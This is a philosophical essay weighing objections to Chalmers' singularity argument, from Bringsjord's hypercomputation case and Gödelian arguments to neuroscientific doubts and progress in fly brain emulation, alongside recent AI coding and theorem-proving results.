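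The port is weaker evidence of independent ability than its size suggests. Claude translated a working design that Sumner had created, with a test suite of about a million checks to show when the result was wrong. Early on, the copies interfered with one another's unsaved work, and Sumner had the instructions changed. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. However, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reported that Anthropic's coding tool has run on the Rust version since a release on 17 June, and that hardly anyone noticed the change. He put the port's cost at about 165,000 dollars at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

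If the standard is a "mediocre novice", AI has already met it. A novice with the same guide, tests and supervisor could not have translated half a million lines in 11 days, and probably could not have done it at all.

The authors had also referred to "highly formal domains" in general, and mathematics is the most formal of them. Ganguly and colleagues' system, which used Claude Fable 5 without additional training, proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection taken from a difficult undergraduate competition. It also proved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in their formal versions. Research problems are a better test, because competition problems have known solutions. In March, Willison (2026) quoted Donald Knuth, a highly respected computer scientist, who had learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several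 weeks. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

### Where this leaves the first premise

People can now perceive something that gives a reason to expect human-level AI, so the answer "Nothing" in "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" is out of date. The premise that human-level AI will arrive is still neither evident nor certain on the paper's scale, but weak rationalism requires only that it be probable, and the evidence the paper cited against that now supports it.

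One reply is that the tests were too easy all along. Vinge anticipated this in 2012, when he wrote that the milestones computers had already passed were "not trivial, except as claimed to be so after they were attained". The tests at issue were chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, and programming was included because it "would seem to be positively ideal" for computers. It would be odd to count them as evidence only while machines were failing them.

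A better reply, and a true one, is that the tests were necessary conditions for human-level AI but were never meant to be sufficient. A system can hold a conversation and write programs and still do worse than an average person at something else, such as noticing without help that its approach to a long job is failing. The results here don't establish that any system matches an average person in every area.

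However, the first premise allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive. Anyone who denies it now has to think that machines will lack some human abilities for centuries, even if people keep trying to add them and nothing stops them. In 2012 a critic could point out how little progress machines had made on nearly everything a toddler does. Today the critic needs to name a specific ability and explain why machines should take so much longer to acquire it than they took to learn conversation. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Fourteen of those years remain, and human-level AI by then looks a good deal more likely than it did when he said this.

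### From the first premise to the second

Chalmers based the second premise, the step from AI to AI+, on the expectation that people will reach AI by an extendible method. The recent history of language models, the systems described here, suggests that people can extend them quickly. The best result on CLEVER's own scoring, which requires a machine to write the specification as well as the program, rose from one problem out of 161 in 2025 to 59 in 2026. Bursuc and colleagues found that the success rate for proving existing Dafny programs correct rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

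These gains show that the method can be extended towards human ability. A critic may doubt that it can go further, because models learn a great deal from text that people wrote, and a student who only copies a teacher may never become better than the teacher. In programming and mathematics, this objection can be answered because models can also learn from automatic checks. A proof checker accepts a correct proof whether or not any human could have found it, so a model can keep learning from the checker's results after it has run out of human examples. Ganguly and colleagues designed their problem set partly so that others could use it for this kind of training, but they did not try it. Nobody has an equally reliable checker for good judgement or scientific taste.

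The unevenness of present systems also supports the second premise. If a future model matches an average person at the last ability that machines lack, it will probably already be far better than average at mathematics and programming, and better than the best people at some tasks. The first AI would therefore be part of the way to AI+, though it would still have to go from average to outstanding at whatever it had learned last.

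### Why the third premise stays open

The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, which links a system's intelligence to its ability to design further systems. Scores on conversation, programming and proofs measure how able a system is, but not how much more it could contribute to building its successor than the system before it could.

When Claude ported Bun, it rebuilt some of the software it works with, because Bun runs inside the tool through which programmers use Claude. According to Willison, the tool now starts 10 per cent faster on Linux. That is useful, but it doesn't make the next model more intelligent, and an intelligence explosion requires machines to improve whatever makes them intelligent. Ganguly and colleagues built a problem set that a machine could use to train other machines, but even this has not yet been shown to produce such an improvement.

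People cause much of the rapid progress between one model and the next, so that progress is not direct evidence for the proportionality thesis either. Companies hire more researchers and buy more computers while the models improve, and all three changes raise the scores. Testing the thesis would require holding staff and hardware fixed, giving successive models the same research task, and measuring whether the improvement each one achieves grows in proportion to its ability.

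## The argument that a computer cannot build a mind beyond its own class

In his symposium paper "Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle" (2012), Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary intelligent machines could never lead to AI++. He thought mathematics could settle the matter without an experiment. Of all the dismissals of the singularity, this one most directly denies Chalmers' premises. If the argument succeeds, the sequence of machines must stop short of AI++, however much each generation improves on the last.

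### Machines below and above the Turing limit

The theory starts from the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. Bringsjord (2009), in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, gives the example of a machine that starts with two numbers on its tape and stops with their product there. He adds that modern programming languages, neural networks and standard quantum computers can compute the same functions as Turing machines. Some are far faster than others, but he calls efficiency "entirely irrelevant" to which functions a machine can compute.

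Most functions cannot be computed by any of these machines. One is *h*, which made the 2012 programming test impossible. It gives 1 if a program eventually stops when it receives its own text as input and 0 if it runs for ever.

Mathematicians have nevertheless defined imaginary machines that compute *h*. In *Supertask Computation*, the mathematician Joel David Hamkins credits Jeff Kidder with defining the infinite time Turing machine in 1990. Such a machine follows an ordinary finite program, but it can complete infinitely many steps, reach a first infinite stage and continue from there. The contents of its tape at that stage are a kind of limit of the contents at all earlier stages. To compute *h*, the machine writes 0 in a spare square and runs the given program, changing the 0 to 1 if the program stops. At the first infinite stage, the square holds the right answer either way.

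Nobody knows how to build a machine that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. If its first step took one second and each later step took half as long as the one before, it would finish in two seconds. But the hundredth step would have to take much less time than light takes to cross a proton.

Bringsjord calls Turing-level systems M2 and super-Turing systems M3. Hypercomputation means computing a function beyond the Turing limit.

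### The two arguments

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers identified a main argument and a secondary one in Bringsjord's paper. The main argument needs four steps:

1. Ordinary AI is at M2.
2. A system at M2 can never create a system at M3.
3. AI++ would have to be at M3.
4. So ordinary AI never leads to AI++, and one of Chalmers' premises is false.

The argument leaves open which premise that is. If only superintelligence needs M3, the third premise fails, but if anything more intelligent than a human needs it, the second fails. The secondary argument goes directly against the first premise:

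1. Humans are at M3.
2. The resources that people use to create AI are at M2, so AI will always be at M2.
3. So AI never reaches human level.

Mathematics does support step 2 of the main argument, as long as "create" means writing a program. Suppose a program P writes another program, Q. An ordinary third program could then run P, take the Q that P writes and run it on any input. This third program computes whatever Q computes, so Q is at M2 as well. The same reasoning applies to any program that Q writes, and to every later generation. In the Mind Matters interview *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Bringsjord called this "an elementary fact about computability theory that Turing knew full well".

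But an infinite time Turing machine also runs a finite program, and an ordinary computer could write that program out, though it has no device that could run it. The proof covers only programs for ordinary computers, while step 2 has to cover everything an intelligent machine might build.

The fideism chapter presents the secondary argument as a consistent story. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello used it to cast doubt on all three premises, but not to show that any of them is false. They said one can easily prove that AI never reaches human level in this story, and encouraged readers to work out the proof. The proof is that if people can compute *h*, which no program can, then no AI that is a program can do everything people can do. They also assumed that people create AI by a Turing-level process, but the proof does not need this because they had already assumed that AI itself is at that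 level.

The proof depends on two unproven assumptions: that people can compute a function like *h*, and that a machine can reach human level only if it can compute every function people can.

### Whether superintelligence needs a higher class

Chalmers objected to step 3 of the main argument. If humans are at M2, he wrote, then that class already includes an enormous range of intelligence, from mice to apes to ordinary people to Einstein. Bringsjord had given no reason to think that any human is close to the top of the range, so there may be plenty of room in M2 for AI+ and AI++.

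Chalmers' reply is a good objection because the class sets only an outer limit. M2 includes both a program that always prints zero and a program that beats every human at chess. The reply does not prove that AI++ is possible within M2, since something else might limit intelligence, but it shows that the theory of computation sets no such limit within the class.

The fideism chapter relies on the same idea of intelligence when it argues that believers in the singularity must say which functions AI+ could compute that humans could not. For the sake of argument, it treats people as computing machines.

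If those machines are at M2, nobody could meet this demand. A person with enough time, pencils and paper can follow any program by hand, and so can compute whatever a computer can. By the same measure, a patient schoolchild with good instructions is equal to Einstein, so the measure can't be used to decide whether a machine is more intelligent than both.

The authors considered machines that do impressive things without computing any new kind of function. They expected computers to soon be able to drive every vehicle on the planet at once, but called these "just fast processors". In a footnote they imagined machines that read everyone's email and prevent crimes before they happen, and wrote that superintelligence of this sort "may in fact even be likely to materialize". They discounted it because it involves no fundamentally new function. But Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so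 for him, granting that such machines may be likely is a large concession.

In the 2022 interview, Bringsjord argued that if machines cannot climb to a higher class, they can only gain speed. He asked whether anyone thinks Aristotle was clever because he worked quickly. Probably nobody does, but minds and programs can differ in more than speed and class. One program can add the numbers from 1 to a million one at a time, while another multiplies a million by a million and one and halves the result. Both compute the same function on the same hardware, but the second uses a fact about numbers that somebody had to discover. Aristotle presumably had better ideas than other people rather than faster neurons, and Bringsjord would need a further argument to show that better ideas require hypercomputation.

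Like Bringsjord, Wiedermann (2012) linked intelligence to computing power. In *A computability argument against superintelligence*, he modelled cognitive systems as more powerful than classical Turing machines and arranged them in an infinite hierarchy, with some levels above the human one. His argument raises the same question of why greater intelligence should require a higher place in such a hierarchy.

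A more modest point does hold. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh observes that no improvement in performance will make an undecidable problem decidable. An AI++ at M2 could not compute *h*, however clever it was. This limits what AI++ could do, but it is no reason to think AI++ won't exist, since Chalmers defined it as far more intelligent than people and did not require it to solve every problem. Walsh also notes that, in practice, much of AI uses rules of thumb to solve problems that are intractable in the worst case.

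### Building something other than a program

Chalmers also challenged step 2 of the main argument. He pointed out that the theory of computation excludes only a very limited kind of creation, in which a machine uses its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If there are non-computational processes in nature, an AI that could observe and manipulate them might assemble a super-Turing device, even though each instruction it sent to its tools would be a computable output.

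Bringsjord would probably answer as he did in 2022, when he said that a theorem setting a ceiling on machines would be meaningless if they could get past it by creating smarter machines. But people who cannot lift ten tonnes with their arms can build a crane that does. The limit on their arms is still real, because the crane gets its strength from an engine and fuel.

Just as a crane needs a source of energy, a super-Turing device would need a suitable process in nature, and nobody has found one. Random events such as radioactive decay would not help, because random digits do not contain the answers to questions about which programs stop. So Chalmers has shown that Bringsjord's step 2 is unproved for machines that can act on the physical world, but he has not shown that any machine could reach M3. He put the point conditionally, and he needs it only if AI++ has to be at M3.

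### Bringsjord's case that people hypercompute

The secondary argument depends on humans being at M3. Chalmers saw little reason to believe this and said that Bringsjord had given no argument for it in the symposium paper. Bringsjord had argued for it elsewhere, most fully in *Superminds* (2003), written with Michael Zenzen. *What Does Watson 2.0 Tell us About the Philosophy, Theory, & Future of AI?* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2013), a set of slides, summarises the book with a diagram that places persons above the Turing limit and animals below it.

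In 2009 Bringsjord described two kinds of evidence for human hypercomputation, empirical and abstract. Descartes had predicted that machines would never use speech as people do, and would always fail at some tasks because they lacked reason, which can deal with any situation. Bringsjord's empirical evidence was that this prediction still stood. Machines' failures were never strong evidence of hypercomputation, since a machine can fail at a computable task because nobody has yet written the right program.

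The part of the argument about speech has since become much weaker. According to *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), language models use only computable functions, yet judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments often mistook them for the human. This also makes it hard to accept the claim in *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications* (2025) that human language is hypercomputation.

In the 2022 interview, Bringsjord proposed a problem to test whether a machine can think on its feet. If Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, how many more do they need to reach the seventh prime number, and why? He thought a machine had "no chance". The seventh prime is 17, so the answer is nine, which is trivial for systems that now solve Olympiad problems. He also said that AI had never made meaningful contributions to mathematics alongside people, but Claude has since solved the open problem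 that Donald Knuth was working on.

In the 2009 paper, Bringsjord also called it a "brute fact" that logicians and mathematicians reason about functions beyond the Turing limit. They do, but reasoning about a function is different from computing it. The proof that no program computes *h* is a few lines long, and a computer can check it. Bringsjord's own laboratory was trying to automate such reasoning. The 2013 slides list a paper on generating Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from the liar paradox ("this statement is a lie") and another on having machines check and produce infinitary proofs.

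For the abstract evidence, Bringsjord referred readers to a 2004 paper with Konstantine Arkoudas and a 2006 paper with several colleagues. The 2006 paper is based on the busy beaver problem, which asks for the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with *n* states (a measure of the size of its rule table) can write on a blank tape before it stops. No program gives the right answer for every *n*. People have found the answer for some small values of *n*, but a program can also give those answers by storing a list. A finite record of successes cannot show that people compute this function, because they would have to be able to find the answer for every *n*.

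### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument for human hypercomputation comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. It starts from Gödel's proof that no consistent and sufficiently expressive formal system can prove its own consistency. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises the argument, insightful people can nevertheless see that many such systems are consistent, so they know something those systems cannot prove. Since a computer that proves theorems is in effect a formal system, Lucas and Penrose concluded that human minds are not computers.

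However, a second computer with stronger axioms could also prove that the first system is consistent. To show that they are not computers of any kind, people would have to see that the system matching their own reasoning is consistent, and that system might be far too complicated for anyone to judge. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes a different objection from Turing, who said that the argument depends on the machine never making errors, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence". A computer that reasoned as people do would make mistakes too, so Gödel's theorem would not apply to its beliefs.

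Chalmers thought that Gödelian arguments fail and referred readers to his 1995 review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*. There he traced the problem to the assumption that people can know their own reasoning to be sound. Suppose someone is certain that everything they are certain of is true, and they consider the sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence". If they became certain of it, it would be false, so they can never be certain of it. But the sentence claims exactly that, so they have just proved it and are now certain of it. This contradiction arises whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so it gives no reason to think that people are not computers.

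Bringsjord and Arkoudas argued from logical possibility rather than relying on Lucas and Penrose. Their paper, as quoted by Clark in an essay on the website Media Art History, lists whether the mind hypercomputes among the things "we don't know", despite the informal arguments of Gödel, Lucas and Penrose. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of his half of a debate book with Bringsjord, says that no argument against the computability of cognition has been as generally accepted as the halting proof.

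This lack of agreement does not prove that minds are computable. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, the logician Martin Davis wrote that there is every reason to believe that brains execute algorithms. He added that whether they do anything else is unknown, though Ockham's razor suggests they do not.

### Anissimov's reply

The futurist Michael Anissimov replied to the fideism chapter in the same volume. He too appealed to Occam's razor, and said that decades of cognitive science support viewing the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine. He then combined the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything an algorithm can, with the idea that intelligence is a collection of algorithms. Together they imply that an ordinary computer could be intelligent.

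Bringsjord denies the second idea, so this inference would not persuade him. The appeal to simplicity is better, because nobody has observed a person computing a non-computable function. It counts against the further claim that the super-Turing story leaves a reasonable doubt about the premises, but it does not answer the chapter's first use of the story, which needed the story only to be consistent.

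Anissimov also thought that people first feel that humans are special and then look for arguments to support that feeling, such as the claim that human minds are super-Turing. This account of the belief's origin may explain why the idea appeals to some people, but readers can assess Bringsjord's published reasons without knowing what he felt.

### What would follow if people were at M3

In his remaining reply, Chalmers grants that humans are at M3 but denies that AI must stay at M2. If people are natural systems, their intelligence must depend on non-computational processes in nature, and he saw no obvious reason why engineers could not use the same processes in a machine. His definition of AI allows this because it does not require AI to be a computer program. Bringsjord's premise that the resources for creating AI are only at M2 is also odd on his own assumptions, because those resources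 include human engineers, whom he places at M3.

Bringsjord could answer that whatever lifts people above the Turing limit is not physical. The 2013 diagram places subjective consciousness in an "incorporeal realm", and in the 2022 interview he repeated Descartes' objection that if a thought were a physical thing, one could chop it in half. This position is consistent and would explain why engineers cannot copy the human advantage. But the argument would then depend on a kind of dualism in which something nonphysical affects what people do, and the theory of computation does not support that. Chalmers, who is a dualist about consciousness, found little evidence for such effects.

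*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues on different grounds that human-level AI is impossible, because building it would require us to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. It also argues that the common reply, that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, "establishes nothing". This objection has some merit, because the Church-Turing thesis is about algorithms, and applying it to everything in nature takes a further assumption. But Chalmers does not need that assumption if engineers can also use non-computational processes. Nor do people always need a mathematical model of an ability to produce it. Nobody had a mathematical model of conversation when engineers trained the first language models that could converse.

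Even if people are at M3 and machines never leave M2, machines might still match people's behaviour. A person answers only a finite number of questions in a lifetime, and for any finite list of questions there is an ordinary program that stores a good answer to each. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson therefore argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that anyone who claims a machine could never pass the Turing test has to talk about complexity, meaning how much time and memory a program needs, and not just about computability.

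Such a table would be too large to build, and nobody would know how to fill it in, so it is not a route to AI. But because it is possible in principle, the distinction between M2 and M3 cannot by itself rule out a machine that behaves like a person. To rule one out, a critic would have to show that no program small enough to run behaves like a person, or that nobody could ever find one that does.

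## Neuroscientific doubts about machine intelligence

Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation, but other critics start from the brain. They say that it is too changeable or too complicated to copy, or that thinking involves something information processing leaves out. If the brain cannot be copied, Chalmers loses the emulation argument, which he relied on most for his first premise.

### Greenfield's reality checks

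Susan Greenfield was the only neuroscientist among Chalmers' commentators. In the abstract of *The singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers* (2012), she offered her scientific opinion on the three questions in his conclusion as "some reality checks" against his philosophical arguments. Chalmers had asked whether a singularity will happen, how people should negotiate it, and how they could fit into the world that follows. He answered that a singularity is certainly not out of the question, that people should build suitable values into machines and keep the first ones in virtual worlds, and that people should upload themselves gradually and then enhance their minds.

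According to Awret, Greenfield considers the brain non-computational and thinks consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom". She granted that replacing neurons with artificial parts makes sense as a hypothetical, but called it meaningless and unhelpful in reality. That is a fair complaint about gradual uploading, which Chalmers thinks people should eventually do, but a weak one about his thought experiment in which surgeons replace neurons with chips. There he only wanted to know what would happen to experience if the chips did the same job. An impossible scenario can still be informative, as when physicists imagine riding alongside a beam of light.

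She also complained that Chalmers never defined "singularity". Chalmers replied in a footnote that the first sentence of his article defines it. In the version on his website, the definition takes three sentences, but it is on the first page. Two pages later he distinguishes three uses of the word and says which one he will always mean. His numbered argument doesn't contain the word anyway. Its conclusion is that there will be AI++, a term he also defined.

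### Understanding in place of intelligence

Greenfield's more serious objection was that intelligence requires understanding, not only information processing. Chalmers answered that his argument doesn't equate intelligence with information processing, and that a critic can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout. On that version, people should be able to make a machine that understands as well as an average person, by copying a brain or repeating what evolution did. They could then improve the method until a machine understood more than any human, and that machine could create others that understood even more.

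How well the substitution works depends on what understanding is. Suppose one student has memorised the formula for the area of a circle and another understands it. The second can work out the area of a ring and explain why doubling the radius quadruples the area, so a teacher can tell the two apart by asking such questions. If understanding consists of abilities like these, it shows in behaviour, and the substitution hardly changes the first premise.

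But Greenfield tied understanding to consciousness. On her view, a machine without experience could answer every question the teacher asked and still understand nothing. To argue that emulating a brain would produce a machine that understands, Chalmers would then also have to claim that an emulated brain is conscious. He believes this, but his original argument avoids the issue by measuring intelligence by behaviour. Replacing intelligence with understanding therefore makes his argument depend on more than his reply suggests, though he can decline to do so and keep his behavioural measure.

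The third premise would also change, requiring that each gain in understanding bring a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems that understand. Chalmers did not defend this claim separately. A mathematician may understand a proof more deeply than a colleague but be no better at helping others understand it.

### What plasticity would have to block

Plasticity is the way neurons and their connections change with experience. Learning a telephone number, for example, alters the strength of some connections in the brain. According to Chalmers, Greenfield argued that uploading will be very difficult because neurons adapt to new situations rather than being fixed components. She noted that a simulation would have to include all the chemical machinery that lets them adapt.

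An emulation has to reproduce human behaviour, including learning, so it has to reproduce the brain's plasticity. A copy that could not form memories would resemble a patient with severe amnesia. Plasticity therefore bears on the emulation argument's premise that people will be able to emulate the brain before long. It gives no reason to deny that the brain is a machine, since a machine can adjust its own parts, or to deny that a successful emulation would be AI.

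Chalmers replied that the extra chemistry is "a difference in degree rather than a difference in kind". Programmers already know how to make a simulated connection adapt. For example, if a connection becomes 1 per cent stronger whenever the neuron on one side fires just before the neuron on the other, it will be about twice as strong after 70 such occasions. The rules in real brains are far more complicated and differ between types of cell, so a realistic program would be much longer and slower, and somebody would have to discover the rules. But plasticity by itself gives no reason to think that a program could not represent the result.

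This objection defeats the first premise only if nobody manages to simulate plasticity for centuries. Chalmers' three-century timetable has people simulating it well by the end of this century. If Greenfield is right that nobody will do so this century, Chalmers' timetable is wrong, but the premise may still be true. He reports her as claiming only that the work is "very difficult", which does not imply that it will take centuries.

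Her argument works better as an answer to his question about how people could fit into the world after a singularity. The emulation argument requires only some working human brain, so researchers could use typical values for the connections they could not measure and let the emulation learn. Uploading requires one particular person's brain, including the connections that hold that person's memories, so using typical values would produce somebody else.

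### Whether thought is an algorithm

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who in 2009 called Chalmers' performance in a New York talk abysmal, thought AI had little to show for decades of work, probably because human intelligence may not be algorithmic, at least not in the way computer programs are. He argued that machines already had far more computing power and speed than the human mind but were nowhere near intelligent, so power and speed could not be what was missing. He denied that this was mysticism or dualism, since he thought intelligence and consciousness come from the activity of a physical brain. He meant only that the brain is not directly analogous to a computer.

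Chalmers could accept nearly all of this. He wrote that the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The physical brain Pigliucci describes is also a machine in Chalmers' sense, a complex system whose parts and interactions follow laws. Chalmers' definition of AI allows for devices that are not ordinary computers.

He had pointed this out in answer to two earlier critics. Penrose held that the brain relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that it does not follow rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus's view leaves open that the brain works more like a network of simple connected units. Engineers have since built very large networks of that kind, including today's language models, so his point turned out to be useful guidance for building AI. Pigliucci would have to name something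 a physical brain does that no artificial device could do, and he did not name anything of that kind.

Another sceptic in the symposium, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, emphasised culture and the way information depends on its context. Chalmers replied that engineers could place an AI among other intelligent systems, or simulate its cultural environment along with its brain. Igor Aleksander, also a sceptic in the symposium, argued that designing a system more intelligent than people requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of the mind. But a brute-force emulation needs little theory, and machine learning may reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one.

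### The claim that brains are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made a bolder claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They did not say that copying the brain would be very difficult. They said that mathematics rules it out. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, analyses the book in detail, and the core of the argument as he presents it is this:

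1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Engineers can produce human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system in the way this would need.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and so is a singularity.

Complex systems are hard to predict because their behaviour depends on a long history, not just the last step or two, and because a model that averages over space and time loses information. Landgrebe and Smith consider turbulence, which mathematicians still cannot compute exactly, one of the simplest examples. They add that even an approximation will fail, because its results diverge exponentially from reality.

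That last point is somewhat persuasive. If a model of a brain starts with an error of one part in a billion and the error doubles every second, then after 30 seconds the error is as large as the quantity the model is supposed to predict. Measuring the brain a thousand times more accurately at the start would postpone this by only ten seconds. If brains behave like that, nobody will ever be able to predict exactly what a person will do days in advance.

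Rapaport's main reply is that "cannot" could mean either that nobody yet knows the mathematics for modelling complex systems or that no such mathematics is possible. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second, and compare it with the proof that no program can decide which programs stop. But they offer no such proof. They write about what is impossible for "existing" or "known" kinds of mathematics, and cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue that no new kind will come. Rapaport points out that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about the problems that calculus later solved.

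He is right that the proof is missing, but this does not settle the matter in Chalmers's favor. The first premise is about what people will do within centuries, so even a practical obstacle would make it false if it lasted long enough. The example of calculus helps a little more, because calculus is less than four centuries old, and three centuries would be a long time without progress in mathematics.

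Rapaport's second reply is better: human-level intelligence doesn't require the perfect emulation that Landgrebe and Smith ask for. It covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall within it. People drive cars and hold conversations with a very incomplete picture of what is going on, and they make mistakes. Chalmers had made a similar point to Arkady Plotnitsky, who suggested that making an exact copy of a human being might mean repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers answered that a simulation need only match the brain to within something like the brain's ordinary background noise. It would then behave as the person might have behaved, though perhaps not as the person actually would have.

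This answers the point about growing errors. If tiny differences grow quickly in a brain, ordinary noise will also send the same brain down different paths, and nobody thinks a person stops being intelligent because a random fluctuation led to one remark instead of another. Similarly, meteorologists cannot predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a given afternoon three months from now, but their models still simulate realistic weather.

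The weakest step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the claim that emulation is the only way to achieve machine intelligence. Rapaport compares them to people who show that no ladder could reach the moon and conclude that nobody can get there. Bringsjord, who has his own reasons for doubting that machines can match people, told Rapaport that a cup of coffee is also a complex dynamic system, and that someone could build an artefact corresponding to it without the mathematics that describes its flow.

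Landgrebe and Smith also held that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Engineers have since collected enough to train a language model that judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments mistook for the human more often than not. Those conversations were only a few minutes of text messages, so they did not test whether a model can handle any conversation, but the result shows that engineers have more than begun to collect the data.

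### What researchers can emulate now

Work on real brains is a better guide to how hard emulation is than either side's intuitions. This work starts with a connectome, a complete diagram of the connections between a brain's neurons. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into extremely thin sections and image them with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes.

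The first animal to have its connectome mapped was a worm with 302 neurons. The *China Science Daily* journalist 许 (2026) recounts in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that a consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons, in 2024. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of the male fly's whole brain and central nervous system in September 2026 and called it the largest brain map to date. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* gives its size as more than 166,000 neurons. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The biggest project, MICrONS, published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025, with more than 200,000 cells and roughly half a billion connections. The project had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of those neurons while the mouse was alive.

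A wiring diagram shows how a brain is organised but not how it works, though a model built on one can help predict the brain's activity. In 2024 Mason McGill, of the Janelia Research Campus in the United States, and colleagues there and in Tübingen simulated the fly's visual system using only its wiring and a guess about what the circuit does. When they had the network detect moving objects in videos, its predictions of neurons' electrical activity agreed with recordings from real flies.

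许 reports that in November 2026 McGill presented a digital fly that moves. The team linked the map of the fly's nerve cord to a digital body, connecting each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running down from the brain became active in much the same pattern as in living flies. Activating those neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn.

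Both results concern what happens inside the animal, which makes them much stronger evidence than demonstrations that only look right from outside. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a model from the company Eon Systems, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections, that makes a simulated body walk and groom itself. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away with time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Nothing in the model changes with use, so the fly cannot learn or remember. Greenfield could fairly say that the model's builders left out the part she had called difficult.

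*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and three coauthors, 2026) showed that realistic movement proves little. The team attached the worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The combination walked very much like a fly, but the team called it biologically meaningless because it corresponds to no animal. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined popular videos in which the male fly's brain seemed to play computer games, and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the projects whose code he could find did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement, and the one that played Beat Saber had been trained so heavily on one track that it could not manage others.

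Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, compare brain emulation today with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's influential 2008 roadmap. The estimated cost of mapping has fallen from 16,500 dollars per neuron for the worm to about 100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording has improved less, and no method yet captures every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Most models still omit the chemicals that change how groups of neurons respond. Nobody knows how to work out what a circuit does from its structure alone, or which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call the second question strictly empirical. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

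A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the female fly's. At 100 dollars per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost 8.6 trillion dollars, and human neurons would certainly cost more to map than those of a fish larva. But the worm's map appeared in 1986 and the fly's, with 460 times as many neurons, in 2024. At that rate of growth, a map of the human brain would appear in about 2107. This extrapolation rests on two points and covers only the mapping, and Pigliucci warned that extrapolation is a bad way to predict anything whose causes one doesn't understand. Still, it suggests that Chalmers' estimate of a century for cells and connections was a little optimistic, and that his three centuries for the whole task were not absurd.

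### Routes that do not copy the brain

Even if the doubters are right that nobody will ever emulate a human brain, the other routes to AI that Chalmers listed remain, including machine learning and artificial evolution. Machine learning produced the systems that now hold conversations, write programs and prove theorems, and their engineers did not copy anyone's brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

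The last abilities machines lack may turn out to need a brain, as a defender of Landgrebe and Smith could argue, but neither the plasticity of neurons nor the mathematics of turbulence helps identify those abilities.

A neuroscientist sees the digital sphinx's realistic walking as a warning, because it comes from the wrong nervous system, but someone who measures intelligence by behaviour, as Chalmers does, sees it as one more sign that the right behaviour can come from the wrong biology.

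Giving up emulation would still weaken Chalmers's case for the first premise. He had already given the evolutionary argument a secondary role, so his case would depend mainly on how far machine learning can go. But the second premise would be easier to defend, since machine learning, unlike emulation, is clearly extendible.
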